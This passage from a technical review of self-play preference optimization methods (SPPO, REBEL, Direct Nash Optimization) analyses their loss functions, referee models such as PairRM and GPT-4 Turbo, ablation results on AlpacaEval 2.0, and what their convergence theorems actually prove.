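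The coin-flip assumption sets $\log Z$ to $\eta/2$, which is too small unless every response ties with the policy. This follows because a policy's average win rate against itself is always one half and the exponential function is convex. If every possible response does tie with the policy, no other policy beats it, so it is already an equilibrium of the unregularized game.

For small $\eta$, the constant falls short of $\log Z$ by roughly $\eta^2/2$ times the variance of the win rates, which gives the 0.002 in the example. At $\eta = 1000$, the same three responses have $\log Z \approx 558$, while the constant is 500. Under a strict ranking, the exact update at $\eta = 1000$ would raise the probability of only the top 0.7% of responses, whereas the version with the constant raises the top half.

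Wu and colleagues reply that the constant need not be exact because it acts as a baseline, like the one half in Nash-MD-PG's gradient. This is true at the start of a round if the program trains on everything it sampled, because shifting every target by the same amount then leaves the average update unchanged. It is no longer true once the policy has moved away from $\pi_t$, or if the program trains on selected responses, as it did in the experiments. The constant then affects whether the selected responses become more or less likely overall.

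*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids the approximation. It keeps a regression target for each response but uses quantiles to transform the reward so that $Z$ can be calculated exactly. It also explains that sample estimates of $Z$ are very noisy because a few rare responses with high rewards can dominate the sum.

### The pair form, compared with DPO and IPO

SPPO's targets apply to single responses, while DPO and IPO work on pairs. To compare them, Wu and colleagues consider one pair whose winner is certain, and write

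$$a = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad b = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\eta}$$

for the scaled changes in the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. In SPPO the reference is the previous round's policy. The three losses are then

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(a - b), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{IPO}} = (a - b - 1)^2, \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(b + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

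(IPO's target gap is 1 here because Wu and colleagues scale $\beta$ differently from the formula given earlier.)

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the gap $a - b$. A policy with $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$ has the same gap of 1 as a policy with $a = -0.2$ and $b = -1.2$, so both have a DPO loss of 0.31 and an IPO loss of zero. But the second policy makes both responses less likely than before, including the winning one, and shifts that probability to responses that the referee never compared. SPPO's loss is zero for the first policy and 0.98 for the second.

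A little algebra shows where the difference comes from:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)^2$$

The pair form of the SPPO loss is half the IPO loss plus half a penalty on $a + b$. The penalty keeps the winner's gain equal to the loser's loss, so the winner's likelihood has risen at the minimum. Wu and colleagues consider this especially important when each prompt has only one pair. They cite Pal and colleagues (2024), who observed that DPO lowers the loser's likelihood but barely changes the winner's.

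The argument applies at the minimum of the loss, and training may stop well short of it. At the start of a round $a$ and $b$ are both zero, and all three losses push the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down with equal strength. The penalty takes effect only as $a + b$ moves away from zero, which happens slowly with $\eta = 1000$, so at this setting it only weakly guards against falling likelihoods. Because the network's weights affect many responses at once, both log-probabilities can fall. If the winner's has fallen by 30 and the loser's by 50, then $a = -0.03$ and $b = -0.05$, and the pull that would restore the winner is only about a twelfth as strong as the pull that widens the gap.

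### REBEL: cancelling log Z

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, took the other way out of the problem with $Z$. Like DPO, REBEL compares two responses to the same prompt, so that $\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a regression on differences:

$$\left( \frac{1}{\eta}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)} \right] - \big[ r(x,y) - r(x,y') \big] \right)^2$$

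Gao and colleagues designed the method for a reward model, but an appendix extends it to general preferences by using each response's win rate against the current policy as $r$. The extended method estimates the difference in $r$ between two responses by comparing both with a third sample. It resembles SPPO except in how it handles $\log Z$.

In the three-response example, the target gaps at $\eta = 1$ are 0.12 for $a$ over $b$, −0.15 for $b$ over $c$ and 0.03 for $c$ over $a$. They add up to zero, so one policy can satisfy all of them, and it is the policy in the table's last column. The preferences form a cycle, but win rates against a given policy can't, because they assign one number to each response.

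REBEL thus avoids SPPO's approximation but shares IPO's weakness, because a loss on differences doesn't constrain $a + b$. This can matter with two responses per prompt, though it wouldn't with enough linked pairs, since the probabilities have to sum to one. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* similarly argues for targets on individual responses because an absolute signal contains strictly more information than a relative one, and the difference affects training when the data cover few responses. SPPO gets such targets by using a constant that is usually wrong.

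SPPO and REBEL both use the size of a win, which DPO's usual loss discards, and Gao and colleagues measured how much this helps. They ran iterative DPO in their own code by replacing REBEL's squared loss with DPO's loss and the reward difference with a winner-or-loser label. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's output to a human-written reference 55.1% of the time for a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, against 47.2% for iterative DPO. At 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 70.2% and 63.1%.

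A chat experiment gave a more mixed result. REBEL and DPO trained on the same pairs, the best and worst of five responses, and were tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against reference answers also written by GPT-4 Turbo. After an adjustment for length, REBEL's win rate was 48.3% and DPO's was 44.9%, but without the adjustment they were almost level, at 41.8% and 41.6%. Both experiments used scalar reward models, so they support regression on magnitudes but don't test it with a pairwise referee.

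### PairRM, the frozen referee

SPPO's targets depend on the referee's probabilities, not just its choice of winner. As the referee, Wu and colleagues used PairRM, which grew out of a system for combining the outputs of several language models. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued that good models' answers often differ only subtly, and that a network scoring each answer alone may miss the difference. Their network therefore reads the prompt and both answers as one sequence, so its attention layers can relate words in one answer to words in the other. It then gives each answer a score that is valid only for that pair. The original network was trained on automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer, and PairRM, the later version, on six preference datasets.

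Wu and colleagues treat PairRM's output as a relative score $s(y, y')$ and convert it into a win probability with the logistic function, $P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma(s(y, y'))$. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same function, but its $s$ is the difference between the two responses' fixed scores, so $s(y_1, y_2) + s(y_2, y_3)$ must equal $s(y_1, y_3)$. PairRM scores each pair separately, so its scores need not satisfy this equation. It can therefore represent cyclic preferences, although this doesn't show how often it does.

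The architecture also doesn't guarantee that $s(y, y') = -s(y', y)$. Jiang and colleagues note that swapping the two answers can change the result, because the network encodes each word's position. They shuffled the order during training to teach the network consistency. The preference game requires exact consistency, which a developer can get by running each comparison in both orders and averaging.

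The referee's verdicts are also fallible. According to LLM-Blender's model card, PairRM agreed with human judgments 59% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, compared with 34% for random guessing and 64% for GPT-4. On a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it reached 84.6%, against 88.7% for GPT-4. These results are impressive for such a small network, but a policy trained on its verdicts still learns from many that differ from human judgments. PairRM also can't process long answers in full. It accepts at most 2,048 tokens in total, so a 100-token prompt leaves 974 for each answer, and the program cuts off the rest.

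In an example on PairRM's model card, the prompt is "hello!" and PairRM scores "hi!" against an obscene dismissal at 1.90, which the logistic function converts to a win probability of 0.87. Most developers would probably want a figure much closer to one. The error doesn't affect DPO, which needs only the winner, but SPPO would regress on the probability itself. *S-SPPO* (2026) makes this objection more generally. It calls the distance of SPPO's win rates from one half uncalibrated, and rescales it according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

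### The pipeline

Wu and colleagues trained two policies, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 that they split into three parts, one for each round, to avoid overfitting. UltraFeedback is also among PairRM's six training datasets, so the referee judged answers to a familiar kind of prompt. Each round ran as follows:

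1. The current policy generates five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, at temperature 1.
2. PairRM compares the responses to each prompt with one another. Five responses form ten pairs, which makes about 200,000 pairs per round.
3. The program averages each response's relative scores and keeps only the responses with the highest and lowest averages.
4. For these two, it also averages the win probabilities against all five samples, including the response itself, which counts as a tie. This gives $\hat P$.
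5. The policy trains on the squared loss with $\eta = 1000$, and its weights after one pass through the prompts become the starting point of the next round.

Keeping two responses made the comparison with iterative DPO fair. The setup followed that of Snorkel, a company that had trained the same Mistral model through three rounds of iterative DPO with PairRM. But the derivation assumes that the training responses are a random sample from the policy, which the best and worst of five are not. Steps 3 and 4 can also rank responses differently, because one lopsided victory raises an average of scores much more than an average of probabilities, so the response kept as the winner may not have the highest win rate.

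With $\eta = 1000$, the policy can't reach the minimum of the loss for clear winners. A response that beats the other four with near certainty has $\hat P = 0.9$, so its log-probability should rise by 400. But if it has 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.6 each, its log-probability is about −153 and can rise by at most 153, because no probability can exceed one. As long as the actual changes are small compared with the targets, the loss in effect weights each response's gradient in proportion to $\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}$. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' description of SPPO as a form of policy gradient that collects its samples once per round.

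The amount of training is then the main limit on how far the policy moves. The schedule was planned for 18 passes, with the learning rate warming up to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ over the first tenth. Each round used the weights from the end of the first pass, when the learning rate was still rising and had reached little more than half its peak. In the theory, the step size $\eta$ controls how far each update goes, but in these runs much of that control came from early stopping.

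Wu and colleagues chose each model's hyperparameters by its average win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, again with PairRM as the judge. The only check on each training run before the benchmarks therefore came from the same frozen model that had supplied the training signal. Held-out prompts protect against memorized answers but not against PairRM's own errors. If PairRM overrates some feature of a response, a configuration that produces more of it scores better in both training and selection. Wu and colleagues tuned their DPO and IPO baselines the same way, so this gave SPPO no special advantage.

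### How many samples does a win rate need?

Five samples give a rough estimate of a win rate against the whole policy. To see whether this noise matters, Wu and colleagues repeated the Mistral runs, estimating each win rate from just two responses, the winner and the loser. If PairRM gives the winner a probability $p$ of beating the loser, the winner's estimated win rate is $(\tfrac{1}{2} + p)/2$.

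| Round | Length-controlled win rate, 2 samples | Length-controlled win rate, 5 samples | Raw win rate, 2 samples | Raw win rate, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.85% | 24.79% | 23.53% | 23.51% |
| 2 | 26.91% | 26.89% | 27.24% | 27.62% |
| 3 | 28.26% | 28.53% | 28.22% | 31.02% |

The scores are from AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts, so each has a sampling error of up to about 1.6 percentage points. The length-controlled scores never differ by more than that. The raw scores differ by more in the third round, when the policy trained with five samples also wrote longer answers, averaging 2,163 characters against 1,961. Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimated win rates.

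The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the program still generated five responses and used all of them to pick the winner and the loser. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about whether developers could sample fewer. Estimating win rates from two samples also shrinks the targets. A winner that beats every other response with probability 0.9 has an estimated win rate of 0.82 with five samples but 0.70 with two, which lowers its target from 320 to 200. The similar scores therefore suggest that the exact size of the targets matters little in this setup, perhaps because training stops long before the policy reaches them. It is also unclear how much SPPO gains from estimating a win rate against the policy at all, since with two samples the estimate relies on a single comparison between the best response and the worst.

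## Direct Nash Optimization: theory and the version that was run

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) builds on the same self-play update as SPPO and REBEL. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research present it in two versions. They prove convergence for the theoretical algorithm, but all their experiments use DNO-Prct, a practical version that trains on pairs of responses with DPO's loss. GPT-4 Turbo is the referee and also writes some of those responses.

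### Matching two rewards

The theoretical algorithm uses the same reward as SPO, a response's win rate against the current policy, but without the rescaling:

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\, P(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

The self-play update multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ is the reciprocal of SPPO's step size $\eta$. Any policy $\pi$ is the result of such an update for some reward. Solving for that reward gives the policy's *internal reward*:

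$$r_{\pi,t}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_t(x)$$

DPO uses the same rearrangement, with the reference policy in place of $\pi_t$. If the internal reward equals the win rate for every response, $\pi$ is the updated policy, so training fits the internal reward to the win rate.

As in DPO and REBEL, the term with $Z_t(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. DNO therefore works with two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and passes both differences through the logistic function:

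$$z = \sigma\big(r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \hat z = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the target and $\hat z$ is the policy's prediction. The loss is the cross-entropy between them:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DNO}} = -z \log \hat z - (1-z)\log(1-\hat z)$$

It is smallest when $\hat z = z$, that is, when the two differences are equal. REBEL's squared loss has the same solution when win rates are the reward.

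In the three-response example used for SPPO, $c$'s win rate is 0.15 higher than $b$'s. With $\beta = 1$, the target for $c$ over $b$ is $\sigma(0.15)$, or 0.537. The update therefore raises $c$ relative to $b$, even though $b$ beats $c$ in 80% of direct comparisons. This is the right update for the game, because $b$ does badly against $a$, the policy's most common answer.

The equation $\hat z = z$ should hold for every pair of responses, so DNO can use pairs from any source, whereas PPO has to sample from the policy it is updating. The source affects only how much data a good fit requires. Rosset and colleagues use this freedom to add responses from a stronger model. They also collect responses in one large batch per round. They call this "batched on-policy" sampling but admit that it stretches the term. After the last round, the theoretical algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the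 policies, and the convergence proof applies to that mixture. An appendix adapts DNO to the KL-regularized game using Nash-MD's mixture, but the experiments do not include this variant.

### From soft targets to DPO's loss

The theoretical loss requires accurate win rates, but a developer can run only a few comparisons per response. Rosset and colleagues therefore pick a clearly better and a clearly worse response and set the target $z$ to 1 instead of calculating it. The second term of the loss disappears, leaving $-\log \hat z$, which is DPO's loss with the previous policy as the reference.

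However, the true target can't come close to 1. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and $z$ is at most $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. To get around this limit, Rosset and colleagues multiply both the rewards and $\beta$ by a constant $c$. The exact update depends only on $r_t/\beta$, so it stays the same, while the target becomes

$$z = \sigma\big(c\,[\,r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2)\,]\big)$$

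If the win rates differ by 0.5, $c = 6$ gives a target of 0.95, but if they differ by 0.1, the same target requires $c = 30$. A larger $c$ raises the coefficient in the loss to $\tilde\beta = c\beta$, and according to the paper's analysis, each round then needs more data to approximate the exact update. DNO-Prct therefore keeps only pairs with a large margin, for which a moderate $c$ is enough.

Replacing 0.95 with 1 removes the point at which training should stop. With a target of 0.95, the loss is smallest when the scaled gap between the two responses reaches 3, whereas DPO's loss has no minimum. Every pair that passes the filter gets the same target, however large the margin of the win. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), who re-implement DNO-Prct in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, point out that all pairs also have the same gradient weight at the start of a round,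 because the policy and the reference are then identical. As with SPPO, the amount of training largely determines how far the policy moves.

The coefficient used in practice also fits the argument poorly. Rosset and colleagues expected $\tilde\beta$ to be relatively large, but set it to 0.05 or 0.1 in their runs. With $\tilde\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 6$, the original $\beta$ is about 0.017. If one response's win rate is 0.5 higher than another's, the exact update then multiplies its relative odds by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. After such an update, the policy almost always picks the response with the highest win rate, but the proof that the average policy converges relies on small steps. Tsai and colleagues also used 0.1. They suggest testing the scaling argument by varying the coefficient at a fixed margin, but did not run that experiment.

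Two experiments tested the margin filter. Rosset and colleagues trained a policy with ordinary offline DPO on 63,000 existing pairs, then repeated the run with only the 42,000 pairs whose scores differed by at least one point out of ten. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.6% to 11.6%, a gain not much larger than the sampling error. Tsai and colleagues raised the minimum margin in DNO-Prct from one point to five, which cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled (LC) win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. Filtering thus seems to save computation with little loss of performance. Neither experiment shows that the remaining pairs have nearly hard targets, since a large gap in a referee's scores need not mean a large gap in win rates.

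### One round of DNO-Prct

The policy in the original experiments was Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Rosset and colleagues divided the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts, one for each round, and had GPT-4 Turbo answer every prompt in advance. They call these answers *gold* responses. Each round then has five steps:

1. The current policy generates five responses to each prompt at temperature 0.7. A simple filter marks highly repetitive ones as losers.
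2. GPT-4 Turbo reads the prompt with all six candidates in a single query, briefly justifies its verdicts and scores each candidate on a 6-point scale.
3. The program forms pairs. The winner must score 5 or 6, and the loser must score at least two points less. If the policy wrote the winner, a one-point lead is enough, because gold responses rarely score below 5.
4. The program adds old pairs, up to 30% of those from the previous round, 15% of those from the round before that, and so on. This replay is meant to stop the policy from returning to earlier bad habits.
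5. The policy trains on all these pairs with DPO's loss for at most one pass, using the previous policy as the reference.

At the end, the developer keeps whichever policy does best on validation data, not the mixture.

The scoring instructions are cumulative. A response earns one point for having the form of an answer, a second for being relevant, and a third for addressing a substantial part of the question. It earns the fourth for answering nearly everything correctly, the fifth for being entirely correct and well organized, and the sixth for also being concise and showing expert knowledge.

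These scores replace the pairwise comparisons in the algorithm as written, which ranks each response by how often it beats the others. The main reason is cost, since six candidates form 15 pairs and comparing each pair separately would require GPT-4 Turbo to read every candidate five times. Even with one query per prompt, scoring was the most expensive step. In a larger experiment, scoring responses to about 100,000 prompts cost around $34,000 per round, compared with $6,000 for generating the policy's responses.

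### What happens to cycles

Rosset and colleagues conclude that a carefully designed iterative DPO "could approach the Nash equilibrium of any given general preferences". The scoring step makes this doubtful, because each candidate gets one number and the higher number always wins, so the pairs for a prompt can never form a cycle. Replay can't introduce one either, because each prompt belongs to only one round.

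A consistent ranking within a round does not by itself contradict the theory, because win rates against a given policy can't form a cycle either. Cyclic preferences affect training between rounds, when the policy changes and the win rates change with it.

There is no comparable reason for scores based on fixed criteria to change. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo gives $a$ six points, $b$ five and $c$ four. Every round favors $a$, and the policy eventually gives that answer every time, even though $c$ beats it in 80% of direct comparisons. The preference game was meant to replace this reward-maximizing solution.

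Rosset and colleagues defend their method by describing GPT-4 Turbo as a "best-effort general preference model" because it is shown the candidates side by side. Their data suggest that a response's score does depend partly on the responses scored with it. In the third round, the gold responses averaged 4.59 points next to the DNO policy's responses but 4.87 next to those of a policy trained with a stricter pair rule. The gold responses were the same in both runs, and matching prompt counts suggest that the prompts were too. A difference of 0.28 points is far from showing that the scores behave like win rates. It also means that a referee with frozen weights and instructions can score the same response differently depending on what else is in the query.

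GPT-4 Turbo's preferences contain cycles when it compares responses in pairs. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds them in all four of its test scenarios, generally more often when the competing models are close in quality. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports similar inconsistencies in language-model judges and traces most of them to ties. It also reports cases in which the response with the lower score wins the direct comparison. The scores used in DNO-Prct cannot represent cycles, and its margin rule also discards the close comparisons where cycles are most likely.

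If such cycles are mostly noise, excluding them may do no harm, but then the method no longer needs a general preference function, and its results provide little evidence about the benefits of having one. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduced a later algorithm in the same family, classifies DNO-Prct as an online version of DPO. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments didn't test cyclic preferences or evaluate the mixture of policies covered by the theorem.

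Scores can also fail to capture preferences that don't involve cycles. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's numeric scores tied in 67% of pairs, whereas direct comparison by GPT-5 almost always produced a winner. A 6-point scale is also likely to produce many ties, and DNO-Prct gets no training signal from them.

### GPT-4 Turbo as referee and teacher

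GPT-4 Turbo acts as a referee when it scores responses and as a teacher when it writes them, but the preference game has no teacher. When one of the teacher's gold responses wins a pair, DPO makes the policy more likely to produce text that a stronger model wrote, which is a form of distillation. Even the win-rate estimate in the written algorithm departs from pure self-play, because each of the policy's responses is compared with four others from the policy and one from the teacher.

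The mix of new training pairs changed considerably over the three rounds:

| Round | Gold response beats policy's | Policy's response beats gold | Policy's response beats another of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 |
| 2 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 |

In the first round, half the pairs trained the policy to favor the teacher's response. In the third, 64% trained it to favor its own response over the teacher's, partly because the policy's responses needed only a one-point lead. In that round, 22% of the pairs compared two of the policy's own responses, which is the only kind of comparison in the self-play game.

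Rosset and colleagues tested several ways of using responses from the teacher, GPT-4 Turbo. In their version of SPIN, the teacher's response replaces the human-written one as the automatic winner. DNO-Restrictive uses the referee but keeps only the pairs in which the teacher's response wins. Another run used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's responses, without losing responses.

| Method | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
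|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.76% | 6.99% | 1,174 |
| SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's responses | 11.62% | 7.96% | 1,420 |
| SPIN | 16.18% | 16.13% | 1,922 |
| DNO-Restrictive | 21.61% | 19.21% | 1,795 |
| DNO-Prct | 22.59% | 24.97% | 2,228 |

Imitating the teacher barely helped, so the contrast between better and worse responses matters. The gap of 5.4 LC points between SPIN and DNO-Restrictive suggests that checking whether the teacher's response is actually better also matters. By the third round, DNO-Restrictive found only 9,900 pairs in which the teacher's response won by a large enough margin, whereas SPIN's rule would have produced about 100,000.

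Rosset and colleagues also call it imperative to let the policy learn from cases where it beats the teacher. The evidence for this is weaker. DNO-Prct's raw win rate was 5.8 points higher than DNO-Restrictive's, but its length-controlled win rate was only one point higher, which is within sampling error. DNO-Prct's longer answers may account for much of the raw difference.

Rosset and colleagues also tested whether training in rounds matters by pooling the pairs from all three rounds, shuffling them and training the initial policy on them in a single pass. The LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 18.58%, four points below that of DNO-Prct, so the policy seems to benefit from training in stages. On MT-Bench, however, the pooled version scored higher, 7.70 out of 10 against 7.48. They trust AlpacaEval 2.0 more because it has about ten times as many prompts.

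### Removing the parts one at a time

None of the original experiments ran DNO-Prct without gold responses. Tsai and colleagues did so with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using GPT-4o as both referee and teacher. They also changed the pair rule slightly, allowing a one-point lead only when the policy's response beat the gold response. Each variant trained once, for three rounds, and GPT-4o then judged its answers against GPT-4o's own:

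| Variant | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.90% | 41.77% | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 36.97% | 40.91% | 2,648 |
| Gold response always wins (SPIN's rule) | 35.17% | 41.99% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which the gold response wins | 37.98% | 38.62% | 4,802 |
| No replay of earlier pairs | 35.00% | 41.61% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the LC win rate by about 6 to 9 points. The run without replay started from a different checkpoint, and its drop is closer to 10 points when compared with a matching run with replay, which reached 44.92%. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a policy no longer trained on old pairs may return to behavior that earlier rounds penalized, but they didn't check its responses for this.

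By raw win rate, however, three of the four variants are within a point of the full procedure. The apparent value of gold responses and replay therefore depends heavily on the length adjustment, which Tsai and colleagues have not validated for answers as long as those of the full procedure. Replay has somewhat better support, because removing it also lowered the raw win rate by 3.5 points in the matched comparison. For pairs in which the policy beats the teacher, the two papers agree on the ranking of the three pair rules by LC win rate, but Rosset and colleagues found the largest benefit over DNO-Restrictive in raw win rate, while Tsai and colleagues found it in LC win rate.

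The variant without gold responses is the closest to self-play with a fixed referee. It raised the LC win rate by 5.3 points over the untrained model, compared with 12.2 points for the full procedure. It raised the raw win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 6.3 for the full procedure. The teacher's writing therefore accounts for more than half of the gain in LC win rate but only about a seventh of the gain in raw win rate. Tsai and colleagues caution against dividing the gain among components on this evidence. They also did not run a control that trains once on the first round's pairs with the same total budget, which would show whether sampling new responses each round adds anything.

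Their experiment on the number of samples is harder to reconcile with a game-theoretic explanation. With one response per prompt, the policy had no other response of its own to be compared with, so all 6,733 pairs in that run matched it against the teacher. Yet its LC win rate was 44.90%, slightly above the 43.90% with five samples. If the gains came from estimating win rates against the current policy, removing all comparisons between its own responses should have lowered the win rate. The runs also differed in the number of training pairs, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that comparison with a strong teacher can produce most of the gains.

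Letting the policy's responses win is easier to justify. In the first round, GPT-4o scored them 1.58 points below its own gold responses on average. By the third round they were 0.26 points ahead, and the policy's response beat the gold response in 7,602 pairs and lost in 6,057. SPIN's rule would have labeled all those wins as losses. But the scores don't establish that the policy had overtaken its teacher. Each prompt had five policy responses and only one gold response, and the policy's responses needed a smaller lead to win. The gold response also always came last in the query, so any position bias in GPT-4o would affect the teacher's score systematically. When GPT-4o compared the final policy's answers with its own in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0, the policy won 388 times and lost 416 times.

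## What the convergence theorems prove

SPPO and DNO approximate the same exact update, which multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}$ and rescales. Freund and Schapire proved the theorem behind both methods in 1999 for repeated games. It applies to the average of all the policies that training produces, but developers deploy a single policy, usually the last one. Much of the later theory therefore concerns that policy.

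### A bound for the average policy

In their theorem for SPPO, Wu and colleagues assume that every round produces the exact update. This assumption is called *realizability* because the network has to be able to represent the updated policy. Let $\bar\pi_T$ be the equal mixture of $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$, which picks one of these policies at random and answers with it. If the step size $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, the duality gap of the mixture is $O(1/\sqrt{T})$, so halving the gap takes about four times as many rounds.

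The proof picks any fixed opponent $\pi$ and tracks the KL divergence from it to the current policy. For a single prompt, the argument has five steps:

1. In round $t$, the update raises the log-probability of each response $y$ by $\eta P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t$. Averaged over the opponent's responses, this means that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$ falls by $\eta P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t$.
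2. A policy ties with itself, so the win rates average one half over its own responses. They also lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, then gives $\log Z_t \le \eta/2 + \eta^2/8$.
3. The divergence therefore falls by at least $\eta\,(P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12) - \eta^2/8$ in each round.
4. A divergence can't be negative, so over all $T$ rounds it can't fall by more than its starting value, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1)$.
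5. The opponent's average win rate over the $T$ rounds is its win rate against the mixture. Adding up the rounds and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

$$P(\pi \succ \bar\pi_T) \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1)}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}$$

The policy moves towards any opponent that keeps winning, and that opponent can't keep beating a policy that has become a copy of it. Step 5 needs a frozen referee because with a changing referee the average would combine results from different games.

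If $K$ is the starting divergence, the best step size is $\eta = \sqrt{8K/T}$. With this step size, the opponent's win probability exceeds one half by at most $\sqrt{K/(2T)}$. The duality gap is twice the largest such excess.

For language models, $K$ can be very large. The strongest opponent always gives the same response $y$, so $K = -\log \pi_1(y)$, which is about 153 for the 300-token response in the SPPO example. Since no opponent can have an edge of more than one half, the bound is informative about this opponent only after about 306 rounds. It guarantees an edge of at most five percentage points only after about 30,600 rounds. After three rounds, the bound is informative only for opponents with $K$ below 1.5, which are close to the starting model. Wu and colleagues bound $K$ by its value for the least likely response and call this a large constant, which the $O$ notation omits.

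### What Direct Nash Optimization adds

A real training round only approximates the exact update. Rosset and colleagues bound the error of a single round of their theoretical algorithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{t+1}, \pi^{\star}_{t+1}\big)^2\right] \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{C_t\, R_{\max}^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right)$$

Here $\pi^{\star}_{t+1}$ is the exact update and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the learned policy. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. $N$ is the number of training pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The theorem assumes realizability and that no policy's log-probability for a response differs from the previous policy's by more than $R_{\max}$.

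The coefficient $C_t$ measures coverage. It divides the learned policy's error on responses that the exact and learned policies would produce by its error on the training pairs. If the pairs leave out a kind of response that the exact update favors, the training error can be small while $C_t$ is very large.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that training pairs should come from policies close to the updated one. The current policy is a reasonable source as long as a round changes it only moderately. For fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model, by contrast, they say the two responses in a pair should come from two distinct distributions. The bound therefore supports sampling new responses in every round, even though DNO's loss allows pairs from any source.

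The bound is much less useful for predicting accuracy. For a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 78 billion, while the first round of DNO-Prct used about 61,000 pairs. The squared distance can never exceed one, so the bound, taken literally, gives no information. The paper notes that similar results could hold for an infinite set of policies, but it doesn't work out a bound for a neural network. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors of successive rounds to add to the bound for the average policy, but they don't prove this.

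They answer the objection that nobody would deploy a mixture with a second result, *monotonic improvement*. The exact update maximizes $P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)/\eta$. Keeping the old policy would score exactly one half, so the new policy scores at least that much, and therefore

$$P(\pi^{\star}_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \;\ge\; \frac12 + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\star}_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

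A policy can beat its predecessor without being closer to equilibrium. In the three-response cycle, the exact step with $\eta = 1$ moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.514, 0.274, 0.212). The new policy beats the old one 50.35% of the time, but its duality gap is larger. In a more extreme case, the first policy always answers $a$, the second always answers $c$, the third always answers $b$, and the cycle repeats. Each policy beats its predecessor 80% of the time, while the duality gap stays at 0.6.

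Tsai and colleagues add that the improvement is over the previous policy, as measured by the training referee on the training prompts. Benchmark scores need not rise in every round.

### Why the final policy can drift away

The same three policies show that a theorem about an average policy can imply little about the policies being averaged. Their equal mixture is the exact equilibrium, but each one is far from it, so choosing the best of the three wouldn't help.

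With exact updates, the final policy can even move steadily away from the equilibrium while the average approaches it. Applying step 1 of the proof to the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ gives the change in its divergence from the current policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) = \log Z_t - \eta\, P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t)$$

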